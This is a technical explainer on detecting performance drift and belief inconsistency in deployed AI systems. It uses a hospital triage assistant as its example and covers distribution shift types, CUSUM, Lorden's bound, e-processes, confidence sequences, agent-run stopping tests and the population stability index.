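# Detecting performance drift and belief inconsistency in deployed AI systems

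## What do drift and belief inconsistency mean in a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system handles real cases rather than the test cases its developers used before release. Two kinds of fault can appear during use. Drift is a change over time in the system's performance, or in the data or software that determine it. Belief inconsistency is a conflict between what different parts of the system state, store or act on about the same situation. Methods exist for detecting both, but practice lags behind them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

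### An example: a hospital triage assistant

An emergency department might use a triage assistant with three components. A document reader extracts facts from referral letters and old notes. A risk model uses the hospital's structured records (tables of ages, vital signs, prescriptions and so on) to estimate the probability that the patient will need a bed and the probability that the patient has pneumonia. A language model turns the output of the other two into a few lines of advice for the triage nurse.

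When the hospital tests the assistant in spring, its bed prediction is wrong for 10% of patients. By the following winter, it is wrong for 16%. Nobody has changed the software, and no error message has appeared.

A different failure occurs when a 78-year-old woman comes in after falling and hitting her head. The document reader extracts from her doctor's letter that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner that makes bleeding inside the skull more dangerous. The hospital's prescription table has no entry for warfarin, and the risk model treats the blank as "no blood thinner". The assistant now has contradictory information about whether she takes a blood thinner, and its advice relies on both versions.

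Something close to this gradual decline has been measured on real hospital data. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built an admission model from 133,814 visits to a hospital in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017, left it unchanged, and ran the 455,496 visits of 2018 to 2023 through it quarter by quarter. Its average daily error in forecasting beds was 0.04 on the 2016–17 data and 7.42 over the six later years. Part of that gap may reflect an unusually low baseline, since the 0.04 figure comes from the same two years as the training data. But the later figures also varied widely, from 0.47 to 13.1 beds, and performance fell most in early 2022, during the state's first major COVID-19 wave.

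Over the same period, the model's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen discharged one. A model can rank patients correctly even when its probabilities are all too high or too low, but a bed manager who adds up those probabilities needs them to be accurate. Whether this model got worse therefore depends on whether the hospital needed it to rank patients or to give accurate probabilities.

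Conflicting records are common too. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare 105 clinical notes with the same patients' structured tables. The tables did not support 2,195 of the 8,042 items in the notes (27%), and the share was 42% in discharge summaries. The count includes entries that are missing from the tables as well as entries that contradict the note, so it does not mean that a quarter of the records are false. In the warfarin case, though, a missing entry was enough to cause the damage, because one component treated a blank as a "no".

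### How the data can shift

Let x stand for everything the assistant receives about a patient, and y for the correct answer, for example whether the patient did need a bed. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two among the patients who come through the door. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is the mix of patients. P(y | x) is the chance of each answer for a patient who presents in a given way. P(y) is how common each answer is overall, and P(x | y) is how patients with a given answer tend to present. Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes and which stays the same.

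Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a large nursing home opens near the hospital. The assistant is then used for many more patients over 85, but an 85-year-old with a given set of symptoms is as likely to need a bed as before.

Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia becomes far more common in January, while people who have it cough and run fevers much as they did in August. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) opens with nearly the same example, in which 0.1% of patients in the training data have pneumonia, but the unchanged model flags 5% in January. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), assuming label shift makes sense for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms.

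Label shift can make the probabilities a model has learned wrong. Suppose 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 20% of other patients do. If 2% of arrivals have pneumonia, the probability of pneumonia given a cough is (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2), or about 8%. If 10% of arrivals have it, the same formula gives about 31%. A model that learned the 8% figure would now greatly underestimate the probability, even though pneumonia patients cough as often as before.

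Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). For example, the hospital opens a same-day clinic for chest pain and sends home patients it used to keep overnight, so the same presentation now has a different correct answer. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of emergency admissions during COVID-19, also uses changed hospital procedure as its example. New diagnoses can cause concept drift too. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes hazy patches on a chest X-ray that doctors would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia and, after 2020, might label COVID-19 pneumonia.

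These categories can overlap. In the cough example, label shift changed P(y | x) too, which is why the strict definition of concept drift that Dolin and colleagues use also requires P(x) to stay fixed. Other sources use the term differently. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies it to any change in P(x, y), and the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on monitoring medical devices treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as synonyms. Anyone reading a vendor's claim to "detect concept drift" should find out which meaning the vendor intends.

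Real changes also mix these types of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic can make a disease more prevalent while mutations and partly effective vaccines alter its symptoms. Neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption then holds. Under the conditions set out in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), one cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift from data alone. Statistical tests on the inputs can show that something has changed, but a hospital usually needs outside knowledge, such as news of the clinic opening, to identify what.

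### World change and system change

A shift type describes a pattern in the data but doesn't identify its cause. It is useful to divide causes into world change and system change. World change brings new inputs or new correct answers, which alters P(x, y). System change alters the weights, software, prompts or hardware, and therefore f, the whole assistant from incoming records to finished advice. The assistant's performance depends on both P(x, y) and f.

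The nursing home, the winter pneumonia and the chest-pain clinic are all examples of changes in the world. The system can also change. If a vendor replaces the language model overnight, or an engineer rewords its prompt, the same patient can get different advice on Tuesday than on Monday even though the patients haven't changed.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising false alerts (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*).

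The same letter warns that a routine update to record-keeping software can redefine the variables a model takes as input. This is a system change if f includes the software that feeds the model, but it resembles a world change to an engineer who looks only at the risk model, because the inputs have changed while the model has stayed the same. The repair may be to correct the mapping between old and new variables, without retraining the model.

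A model's performance can drift even if the model itself is never changed. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organisation, excluding any that had been retrained or had their thresholds changed. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, drifted across the systems, often before their ability to rank patients visibly declined. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patient population. The study is observational and cannot prove that workflow was the cause, but it is a reason to monitor how data reaches a model as well as changes in the patients.

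### Measuring a fall in performance

A label is the correct answer for a case. Some labels come quickly, such as whether a patient got a bed, which the hospital knows by the next morning. Others take weeks of chart review, and if a patient with undiagnosed pneumonia goes home and never returns, the label may never arrive.

Risk, in the statistical sense, is the expected loss of a model on the cases it meets:

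R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here ℓ is a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each pairing of prediction and correct answer. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. (The triage assistant's "risk model" instead estimates the danger to a patient.) The baseline is the period or dataset that represents acceptable performance, here the spring test with its 10% error rate.

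A hospital won't want an alarm for every tenth of a point, so it sets a tolerance, ε, which is the extra risk it will accept. With a tolerance of 3 points, a shift is harmful if it pushes the error rate above 13%. Podkopaev and Ramdas call any other shift benign and argue that monitors should ignore it. The shift caused by the new nursing home might well be benign, if the model handles very old patients as well as younger ones. Choosing ε is a clinical decision. A shift that counts as benign can still harm some patients, because the overall error rate may stay under 13% while errors among those over 85 double.

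The measured risk also depends on which cases go into the average. Podkopaev and Ramdas, and more recently *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), define a running risk that averages over all cases since monitoring began. Nine months at 10% followed by one month at 16% give a running risk of 10.6%, which is within tolerance even though the latest month is not.

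Any test for a harmful shift can raise a false alarm, which is an alarm when no change of the kind tested for has happened, or miss a real change. Power is the probability that the test detects a change of a given size. Suppose the true error rate has risen to 16%, and the hospital checks a single batch of labelled cases with a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true rate is at the 13% limit. With 200 cases, the power is roughly 36%, so the test will probably miss the change. With 1,000 cases, the power is roughly 86%.

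Those extra cases take time to collect. Detection delay is the number of cases, or the time, between a change and the alarm. At 40 labelled patients a day, 1,000 cases take 25 days, plus any wait for the labels. Testing every day instead of once shortens the delay, but repeating an ordinary 5% test daily raises the overall chance of a false alarm above 5%. An anytime-valid test avoids this because its error guarantee holds however often one checks the data.

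### What counts as a belief

Monitoring a deployed system requires only a plain definition of belief: a proposition or probability that a component states, stores or acts on, with no claim about the component's inner life. The document reader's stored field "warfarin: yes", the risk model's 12% and a sentence in the written advice are all beliefs in this sense. This definition is plainer than the two that *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts: an epistemic view, on which to believe something is to hold it true, and a functionalist view, on which a belief is whatever guides behaviour.

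For language models there is now evidence that the word earns its keep. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different prompts to each model about each of 500 cases in three settings, one of them screening for chronic kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision such as whether to test the patient. From a model's answers to some prompts they inferred one number, z, between 0 and 1, and used it to predict the answers to the rest. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed

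logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are constants fitted for each prompt. For the most capable models, predictions from z put the held-out answers in the right order in about 80% to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse. The experiments cover only questions with two possible answers, and they measure whether one number predicts a model's behaviour. A model can act quite steadily on a z that is wrong.

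### Three comparisons, one of which measures accuracy

A consistency check tests whether several beliefs can all be true, or can all come from one probability distribution. It can compare one model's answers with each other. For example, the language model gives a 30% chance that the woman with the head injury needs a bed and, when asked separately, an 80% chance that she can go home. If exactly one of these must be true, the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Probabilities are coherent if they jointly obey the axioms of probability. Because these don't, anyone allowed to bet at them could build a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens.

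A check can also compare one component's beliefs with another's, for example when one records "warfarin: yes" and the other records "no blood thinner". The two beliefs must concern the same fact at the same time. If a doctor's letter from March lists warfarin and the patient stopped taking it in May, a June record without it doesn't contradict the letter. Kwon and colleagues' automated checker filters out past history and future plans for this reason.

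Comparing beliefs with the world means finding out whether she is on warfarin, by calling her pharmacist or running a blood test. Only this comparison measures accuracy. Psychologists who study human judgment make the same distinction between coherence and correspondence, or fit with the facts. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, proposes dividing coherence further into coherence within one person and between people, and reports an argument from engineering that more coherence does not necessarily bring more correspondence.

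When two beliefs cannot both be true, at least one is false, so a contradiction shows that there is an error but not where it is. Agreement does not prove that either belief is true. For example, if the document reader and the prescription table both draw on the same outdated letter, they will agree and both be wrong, and comparing them will never reveal this shared error.

### Failing one check and passing the other

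Drift detection compares a system's current behavior with its past behavior, while consistency checking compares the system's beliefs with each other at one time. As the triage assistant shows, neither check can replace the other.

In the chest-pain clinic example, the risk model still gives a certain kind of patient a 70% chance of needing a bed after the clinic opens, and the language model still writes "likely admission". The document reader has extracted nothing that conflicts with either, so every consistency check passes. But only 40% of these patients now stay overnight. A drift monitor with access to the labels would find the problem, given enough cases.

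Suppose instead that the clinic never opens, and the patients and software stay as they were in spring. Since the first day, the prescription table has omitted blood thinners for the 3% of patients who get them prescribed outside the hospital. The document reader finds these drugs in the letters, but the risk model treats these patients as not taking them. A consistency check flags the conflict in the first week. The drift monitor raises no alert because the error rate is 10% every month, the same as in the spring test. The fault was already present during that test, so comparing later months with it can't reveal the fault.

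## How is a fall in performance detected when correct answers arrive?

Suppose the hospital learns each morning which of yesterday's patients needed a bed. It can then compare the triage assistant's new errors with the 10% baseline every day. If it runs an ordinary significance test on each day's cases, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it will probably get a false alarm within a month even if nothing has changed. Assuming the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

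When each test uses all the data collected so far, instead of one day's, successive tests overlap and the error grows more slowly, but it still grows. Podkopaev and Ramdas drew yes-or-no outcomes with a true mean of 0.6 and computed a textbook lower confidence bound with a 10% error allowance. When they computed it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, the error rate stayed at its intended level. When they recomputed it as data came in, the share of runs in which the bound had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%.

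One solution is to divide the 5% error allowance among the tests. If day i gets 6/(π²i²) of the allowance, the total never exceeds 5%, however many days the testing continues. But the test on day 30 must then use a significance level of about 0.003%, which leaves it little power. This correction ignores the overlap between the tests, and Podkopaev and Ramdas found that it gave much looser bounds than methods designed for continuous use.

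### CUSUM

E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure in 1954. The Shewhart chart, an older tool, compares only the current observation or batch with a limit. Xie, Zou and colleagues explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) that this ignores the information in earlier observations, which matters most when the change is small.

CUSUM gives each new case a score:

ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

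Here f₀(x) is the probability of the outcome x before the change and f₁(x) its probability afterwards. The score is positive if the outcome is more typical of the changed system. A running total W starts at 0 and follows the rule

W_n = max( 0, W_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n) )

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold b. Because W can't fall below zero, a long good period doesn't leave a negative total that later errors would have to cancel out first.

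When a model's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, each error adds ln(0.10/0.05), or about 0.693, to W. Each correct answer adds ln(0.90/0.95), or about −0.054, so it takes about 13 correct answers to cancel one error. Starting from 0, one error raises W to 0.693, three correct answers lower it to 0.531, and another error raises it to 1.224. A run of 23 correct answers then returns W to 0.

Before the change, the average score per case is 0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.054, or about −0.017, so W keeps returning to zero. After the change, it is 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054, or about 0.0207, so W rises.

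The threshold sets how often false alarms occur. This is usually measured by the average run length, the expected number of cases before an alarm if nothing changes. Setting b = ln 10,000, or about 9.21, guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 cases. After the change, W rises by an average of 0.0207 per case, so it reaches the threshold after about 9.21 / 0.0207, or roughly 450, labelled cases. This first-order estimate ignores details such as how far W overshoots the threshold. At 40 labelled patients a day, the delay is 11 days, with at most one false alarm every 250 days on average. For the triage assistant's own rise from 10% to 16%, the same calculation gives about 530 cases, or 13 days.

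A lower threshold detects a shift sooner but causes more false alarms. Xie and colleagues simulated normally distributed data whose mean rose from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of b = 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations after it occurred. With b = 1, it raised a false alarm on the same data at observation 112.

CUSUM also requires the user to specify f₁, which affects how small a rise it can detect quickly. In the example above, CUSUM is designed to catch a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, and the average score is positive only if the rate exceeds about 7.2%. If the rate rises to 7% and stays there, W still drifts back towards zero and an alarm may take a very long time.

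### Why no method does much better

Gary Lorden was a Caltech statistician whose early work on change detection grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky recount in *Beyond boundaries* (2024). In 1971 he proved a limit on how fast any detector can be. He measured delay in the worst case, by choosing the time of the change and the data before it that make the average delay longest. If a detector's average run length is at least γ, then for large γ its worst-case delay is at least about

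ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀), where D(f₁‖f₀) = Σ f₁(x) · ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. It equals the average CUSUM score after the change, which is 0.0207 in the example. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound intuitively: each case after the change adds D units of evidence on average, and limiting false alarms to one in γ cases requires waiting for ln γ units.

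Lorden also showed that CUSUM reaches this limit as γ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, a result that *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) reviews. Both results assume that cases are independent and that the distributions before and after the change are known. A hospital doesn't know the distribution after the change, and it may know the one before only roughly.

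In this formula, the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay. Going from one false alarm per 10,000 cases to one per 100,000 lengthens the delay from about 450 cases to about 560. Smaller changes in the error rate take much longer to detect. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5% instead of 10%, even the best detector needs about 1,600 cases at one false alarm per 10,000.

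More informative observations would help far more than a better detector. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies the theory to detecting when a language model's output starts to go wrong. It uses 33 measurements taken as the model writes and estimates their combined divergence at about 3.5 per token (a word or piece of a word). That is about 170 times the information in one right-or-wrong label in the 5%-to-10% example, though the estimate depends on a simplified Gaussian model of the measurements.

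Adding a tolerance also lengthens the delay. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* extends the bound to cases where any distribution in a class counts as "no change". The bound then uses the smallest divergence between the new distribution and any member of the class. Suppose the hospital accepts any error rate up to 13% and the true rate rises to 16%. The divergence between 16% and 13% is only about 0.0037, so the minimum delay at one false alarm per 10,000 cases is about 2,500 cases, or two months, compared with 13 days without the tolerance.

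### DDM and ADWIN

Researchers who study learning from data streams developed detectors that don't need f₁. Two of the best known are DDM (Drift Detection Method), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, and ADWIN (Adaptive Windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007.

DDM tracks the error rate p since monitoring began and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases. It stores p and s from when p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by two of the stored standard errors, and declares drift at three. This is easy to compute, but the three-standard-error limit is not adjusted for checking after every case.

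ADWIN keeps a window of recent cases and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a limit that depends on their sizes, ADWIN drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà bound the chance of a false alarm at each step, but not the number of false alarms over a year.

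### Error guarantees that hold at every look

Anytime-valid methods directly solve the problem of repeated testing and are easiest to understand through betting. Suppose a gambler doubts that a model's error rate is still 5%. She starts with £1 and bets on each case at odds that are fair if the rate is 5%. An error doubles her money, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.947. At a 5% error rate, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so she can't expect to gain. At 10%, the average multiplier is 1.053, and her money tends to grow.

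Her wealth is an example of an e-process. This is a quantity that never goes below zero and whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one chooses to stop, provided the hypothesis under test is true. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits the chance that such a quantity E ever becomes large:

P( E_t ≥ 1/α for some t ) ≤ α

If she ever reaches £20, she can reject the 5% error rate with at most a 5% chance of being wrong, however often she has checked her total. The logarithms of her multipliers, ln 2 and −0.054, are the CUSUM scores.

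E-processes do not require known distributions. Let z be any loss between 0 and 1, and let the hypothesis be that its mean is at most m. If a bettor picks a stake λ between 0 and 1/m before seeing z, the multiplier 1 + λ(z − m) has a mean of at most 1 under the hypothesis. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes e-processes as generalisations of likelihood ratios to settings where one can't write down a likelihood.

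Running such a bet against every possible value of m at once gives a confidence sequence. After each case, one keeps the values of m against which the gambler has not yet reached 1/α. The kept set C_t satisfies

P( the true mean lies in C_t for every t ) ≥ 1 − α

A 95% confidence sequence gives a range after each observation, and with probability at least 95%, all of these ranges contain the true mean. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has this guarantee only for a single number of observations, t, fixed in advance. Covering every t requires a wider range. For normally distributed data with variance 1, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, give a confidence sequence whose 95% range after 1,000 observations is the sample mean ± 0.13, compared with ± 0.06 for the ordinary interval.

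### Monitoring risk against a baseline

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to test for harmful shifts. Let R₀ be the baseline risk, R̄_t the running risk over the first t cases and ε the tolerance. The hypothesis under test is that R̄_t never exceeds R₀ + ε. Neither risk is known exactly, so the monitor computes an upper bound U on R₀ from labelled baseline cases and a lower bound L_t on R̄_t from new ones:

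P( R₀ ≤ U ) ≥ 1 − δ₀

P( R̄_t ≥ L_t for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ₁

The method raises an alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε. Without a harmful shift, this can happen only if at least one of the bounds is wrong, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₀ + δ₁. Podkopaev and Ramdas typically split the total allowance equally between δ₀ and δ₁.

The loss must be bounded, but it need not be a simple count of errors. It could be the Brier score, the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, which would suit the bed manager, who adds up the probabilities. Labels may arrive late or in batches, and the cases may come from a distribution that keeps changing, as long as they are independent and the lower bound is of a type that allows a moving average. The monitor needs true labels, but *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*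 reduces the number needed by adding machine-generated ones.

If the baseline sample is too small, the monitor can miss a real rise in errors. A standard formula for U, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √( ln(1/δ₀) / (2n) ) to the measured risk, where n is the number of baseline cases. With 1,000 cases and δ₀ = 2.5%, the margin is 4.3 points. If the hospital measured 10% in spring and tolerates another 3 points, the monitor raises no alarm until L_t passes 17.3%. A true error rate of 16% would probably never trigger it. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses cut the margin for 1,000 cases to about 2.5 points. That would lower the hospital's alarm threshold to 15.5%, which is still close to 16%.

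The main simulation used two overlapping classes and a classifier whose accuracy depended on how common each class was. The tolerance was 5 points, and each of the 250 runs drew 2,000 cases from each of 20 populations. The variance-adaptive bounds detected harmful shifts more often and sooner than Hoeffding's, and betting-based bounds did best. In another simulation, the share of one class rose from 25% to 85% in steps of 10 points every 200 cases. The monitor consistently detected the resulting rise in running risk.

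They also tested image classifiers on corrupted pictures. A network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on digits that had been blurred by motion, overlaid with a zigzag line, or moved to a different position. Only moving the digits consistently set off the alarm, although it is arguably the mildest change to a human eye. A second classifier, for photographs of objects and animals, gave a set of candidate answers designed to leave out the right one at most 10% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. These results support monitoring risk directly, since the visible size of a change was a poor guide to how much it harmed performance.

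### The problem with a long good record

In the image experiments, corrupted pictures appeared from the first monitored case. A deployed system more often works well for a while and then gets worse, and the earlier good cases then hold down the running risk, which is an average over all cases so far. Suppose the risk jumps by 10 points after 1,000 good cases. After k more cases, the running risk has risen by 10k / (1,000 + k) points. It takes 250 more cases to rise by 2 points, and the monitor then needs still more cases to show with confidence that the running risk has passed the limit.

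After T good cases, it takes k = Tε / (Δ − ε) further cases for a jump of Δ in risk to raise the running risk to a tolerance of ε. The delay therefore grows in proportion to how long the system has worked well. For the triage assistant, with a jump of 6 points and a tolerance of 3, k equals T. If the jump came after nine good months, the hospital's running risk would take another nine months just to reach the tolerance.

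Tighter confidence bounds cannot remove the flaw, because it lies in the quantity being monitored. Removing the tolerance helps only partly. Shekhar and Ramdas analysed a detector that raises an alarm when a single confidence sequence becomes inconsistent with its own earlier values, so any change counts. They found that its delay still grows with the length of the good period, T, roughly as the square root of T when T is large.

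### Looking back from the newest case

After each new case, the detector builds one confidence sequence for the risk forwards from the first case and another backwards from the newest. If nothing has changed, both should contain the true risk and so overlap. If the risk has changed, the backward sequence starts with cases from after the change and settles near the new risk before it reaches the earlier ones. The detector raises an alarm when the two sequences no longer overlap. To detect only harmful shifts, it compares an upper bound from the forward sequence with a lower bound from the backward one.

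With each sequence at level 1 − α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. If the risk before the change is known, the bound on the expected delay does not depend on how long the good period lasted. Otherwise, the good period must be long enough to estimate that risk. The point where the two sequences are farthest apart also estimates when the change happened, which could help an engineer match the change to a software update. Shekhar and Ramdas support the accuracy of this estimate with simulations but do not prove it.

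A detector that doesn't know the distributions still takes longer to detect a change. In one simulated run, the mean of normally distributed data moved from 0 to 0.4 at observation 800, and the detector raised the alarm at observation 1,264, a delay of 464 observations. Lorden's formula gives a minimum delay of about 170 observations for this change, even at one false alarm per million observations.

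Building a backward sequence typically requires independent cases. Patients in a winter outbreak may not be independent, because they infect one another and arrive in clusters. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, allow for dependent data by starting a new forward sequence at every case and raising an alarm when no single value lies in all of them. Their method has an average run length of at least 1/α, about twice the earlier guarantee. It generalises a construction by Lorden, in which a new test starts at every case and the first rejection counts as an alarm.

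### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues apply the same idea to e-processes. Imagine that the gambler adds a fresh £1 before every case and bets everything she has. If L_n is the multiplier for case n, her total follows the rule

M_n = L_n · ( M_{n−1} + 1 )

After τ cases she has put in £τ, and if nothing has changed, she can't expect to hold more than that. A process with this property, E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ] for every stopping time τ, is an e-detector. If she raises the alarm at time N, when M first reaches 1/α, then 1/α ≤ E[M_N] ≤ E[N], so the average run length (the expected number of cases before a false alarm) is at least 1/α.

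If we keep only the largest bet instead of the sum of all the bets, the rule becomes M_n = L_n · max(M_{n−1}, 1). When the multipliers are likelihood ratios, this is CUSUM on a different scale. The sum is never smaller than the largest bet, so at the same threshold it raises the alarm at least as early. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the data before the change are hard to model. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so a hospital could average versions tuned to different sizes of change instead of choosing one.

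Shin and colleagues illustrate their method with the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They took an average points difference of −1 or less as the baseline and looked for a rise above +1, assuming only that no game's difference exceeds 80 points. With the average run length set to at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, the detector found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned.

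Restarting doesn't shorten every delay. If a model has a baseline error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 2 points, and its error rate jumps to 20%, the best possible restarting detector with one false alarm per 10,000 cases needs about 360 cases to detect the jump, whenever it happens. The running risk crosses its limit in 250 cases if the jump comes after 1,000 good cases, although confirming the crossing takes longer, and in 2,500 if it comes after 10,000. Restarting therefore matters most for systems that have worked well for a long time, and their owners have the least reason to check them by hand.

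### One false alarm ever, or one a year?

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The guarantees for CUSUM, backward confidence sequences and e-detectors limit only the average frequency of false alarms. Suppose a hospital has 40 labelled cases a day, and false alarms occur at a steady average rate of one per 10,000 cases. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 77% in a year and approaches 100% over many years.

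A restarting detector can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. Shekhar and Ramdas give the sequence that starts at case n an error allowance of 6α/(π²n²), so that the allowances add up to α. Detecting a later change then takes stronger evidence, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The worst-case delay is unbounded because there is no limit on how late the change can come.

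The delay grows slowly as the change comes later. For the rise from 5% to 10%, with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the first-order delay is about 1,060 cases if the change comes at case 10,000, and about 1,500 if it comes at case 1,000,000. CUSUM's delay was about 450 cases. For a change at case 10,000, the stricter guarantee therefore delays the alarm at this hospital by about 15 more days. That may be acceptable if an alarm means switching the assistant off, but is probably too long if it means someone spends an hour reading case notes.

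### Checking an agent before it finishes

Sequential tests can also run within a single task. An AI agent may take many steps, such as searches and calculations, before anyone can tell whether its answer is right. Developers often use a verifier, a second model that scores the work after each step, to stop runs that are going badly. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) turns these scores into a test with a limited rate of false alarms, where a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

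Even with a well-calibrated verifier, a stopping rule can end many runs that would have succeeded. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which 99% of runs score 0.005, 1% score 0.5, and the scores match the true chances of success. Stopping every run that scores below 0.01 would end about half of all successful runs, because about half of them have the low score, even though the threshold suggests a 1% error rate.

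E-valuator instead uses the ratio

M_t = p(scores so far | the run fails) / p(scores so far | the run succeeds)

E-valuator doesn't know either probability exactly, so it estimates their ratio from past runs with known results, using a separate logistic regression for each step. If both probabilities were known exactly, M_t would be an e-process for the hypothesis that the run will succeed, and Ville's inequality would give the threshold. E-valuator instead uses other past runs, recording the highest value M_t reached in each successful one. It sets the threshold high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share α of future successful runs will cross it. This needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues use, a total false-alarm rate of 5% requires 116.

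The researchers tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks, with three agents, including Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). The rate of false alarms, meaning successful runs that were stopped, stayed within the chosen limit on all six. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the limit was 40%. E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Stopping a run whenever the verifier's raw score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failing runs but also stopped 60% of successful ones. Applying E-valuator's threshold procedure to the raw scores, without the ratio, stopped 12% of successful runs but caught only 36% of failing ones, so most of the gain came from combining the scores over time.

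On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens, and the agent's accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, which is 86% of the original. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for comparable accuracy. Saving a sixth of the tokens may not justify losing eight points of accuracy, and a hospital would probably not accept a 40% false-alarm rate. However, the verifiers were weak, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing, and a better verifier should allow stricter limits on false alarms.

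The guarantee assumes that new successful runs come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. Drift breaks this assumption, so E-valuator can't replace a monitor that follows performance over months. If a vendor updates the agent or the verifier, or users start to bring different tasks, the false-alarm limit does not hold until someone collects and labels new runs.

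## What can changes in the inputs reveal?

Banks use models to predict which borrowers will default within the next 12 months. A bank must wait a year to learn how accurate this month's predictions were, but it knows the applicants' incomes and debts immediately. Banks therefore check whether today's applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build the model, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. A hospital that waits weeks for confirmed pneumonia diagnoses can check its patients in the same way. These checks test whether P(x), the mix of inputs, has changed, but they don't measure how often the model is wrong.

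### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) sorts cases into bins, such as age bands, and compares the share of cases in each. If p is a bin's share in the baseline and q its share now, then

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln( q / p )

Suppose half of the hospital's patients were under 60 in spring, and now 60% are. The younger bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.018, and the older bin contributes −0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.022, so the PSI is about 0.04. A bin's contribution is never negative, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

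Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index and its usual thresholds to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. The bank does nothing if the index is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may need to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25.

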